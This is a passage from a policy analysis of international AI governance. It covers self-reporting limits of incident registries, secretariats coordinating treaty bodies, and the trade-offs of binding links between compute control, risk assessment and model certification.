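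These arrangements depend on the responsible country to report and rate its own accidents. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Researchers traced it to the area around a Russian nuclear plant, and Russia denied responsibility. An AI registry would need a way for victims and outside researchers to file reports, because an AI incident might leave no physical trace for other countries to detect.

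AI incidents are also hard to count. The World Internet Conference cites OECD figures that rose from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD collects incidents from news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI.

The mildest way to link several bodies is a coordinating secretariat, whose staff would compare their work, align their timetables and point out gaps. The Basel Convention and two treaties on dangerous chemicals have shared a secretariat since the early 2010s, and their members often hold their conferences together. For AI, the World Internet Conference would base such a system on the UN's digital office. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a mechanism to make national rules work together and a paper on ways to make the institutions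 more coherent.

But a secretariat cannot settle a dispute between its members. The UN Environment Programme has long worked with overlapping environmental treaties whose members have no duty to defer to it. A secretariat for AI might still be worth having, since it could do the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues recommended and would at least be responsible for noticing a problem like HFCs.

### Linking compute control, assessment and certification

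A design that joins these functions has at least six links, and no single device suits them all.

| Link | What has to happen | Device | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment to certification | Certifiers turn new findings into tests | Duty to update the tests or publish reasons for refusing | The finding may be too vague to test |
| Assessment to compute control | Officials revise the compute threshold | Shared threshold, which members can adjust by majority vote | Compute may stop predicting danger |
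| Compute control to certification | Certifiers learn who is training large models | Duty on chip registers and cloud providers to pass on their records | Hidden or scattered chips |
| Certification to compute control | Suppliers stop selling chips to uncertified countries | Market access conditional on compliance | Countries that make their own chips |
| Certification and compute control to assessment | Assessors see test results and incidents | Common registry, with confidential access for assessors | Developers may not report |
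| Separate groups of members | States take on restraint and benefits together | Framework convention whose protocols start on the same day | Nothing starts if one protocol fails |

The third link is probably the easiest to make legally binding. A cloud provider can report a very large training run without judging whether the model is dangerous, and the certifier needs only the customer's name. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could require such reports now, without a treaty.

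The fourth link has more force and would cause more disputes. If a certifier withdrew a country's certificate, exporters in other countries would lose a customer because of a decision their own governments had not made. Those governments would want either a vote on the withdrawal or the right to ignore it. A vote would turn the certifier into a political council, and a right to ignore the withdrawal would make the link voluntary again.

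Governments bargained over who could nominate members of the UN's AI panel even though nobody has to act on its findings. If the panel were part of a central body and its findings could stop a company's training run, governments would probably want to approve the wording line by line, as they do at the IPCC, and the panel would become much slower.

Each binding link makes the design more like the single body it was meant to avoid. If certification depends on the assessors' findings, chip sales depend on certification, and all the protocols have to start together, a state can no longer join one part and stay out of another, and a veto in one part can stop the rest. The five bodies that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose are already close to being one organisation with five departments. The design may still be worth building, but its supporters would have to defend it as a central body and give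 it a voting rule that stops any single member from blocking decisions.

Looser links between bodies are easier to set up. California and the European Commission could adopt the same incident form without a treaty, and the British and American institutes could agree on what counts as a dangerous result. Neither step would oblige anyone to stop a training run. An institution could do that only if it had the authority to overrule a government that wants the run to continue, and dividing the work among several bodies does not make governments more willing to grant that authority.
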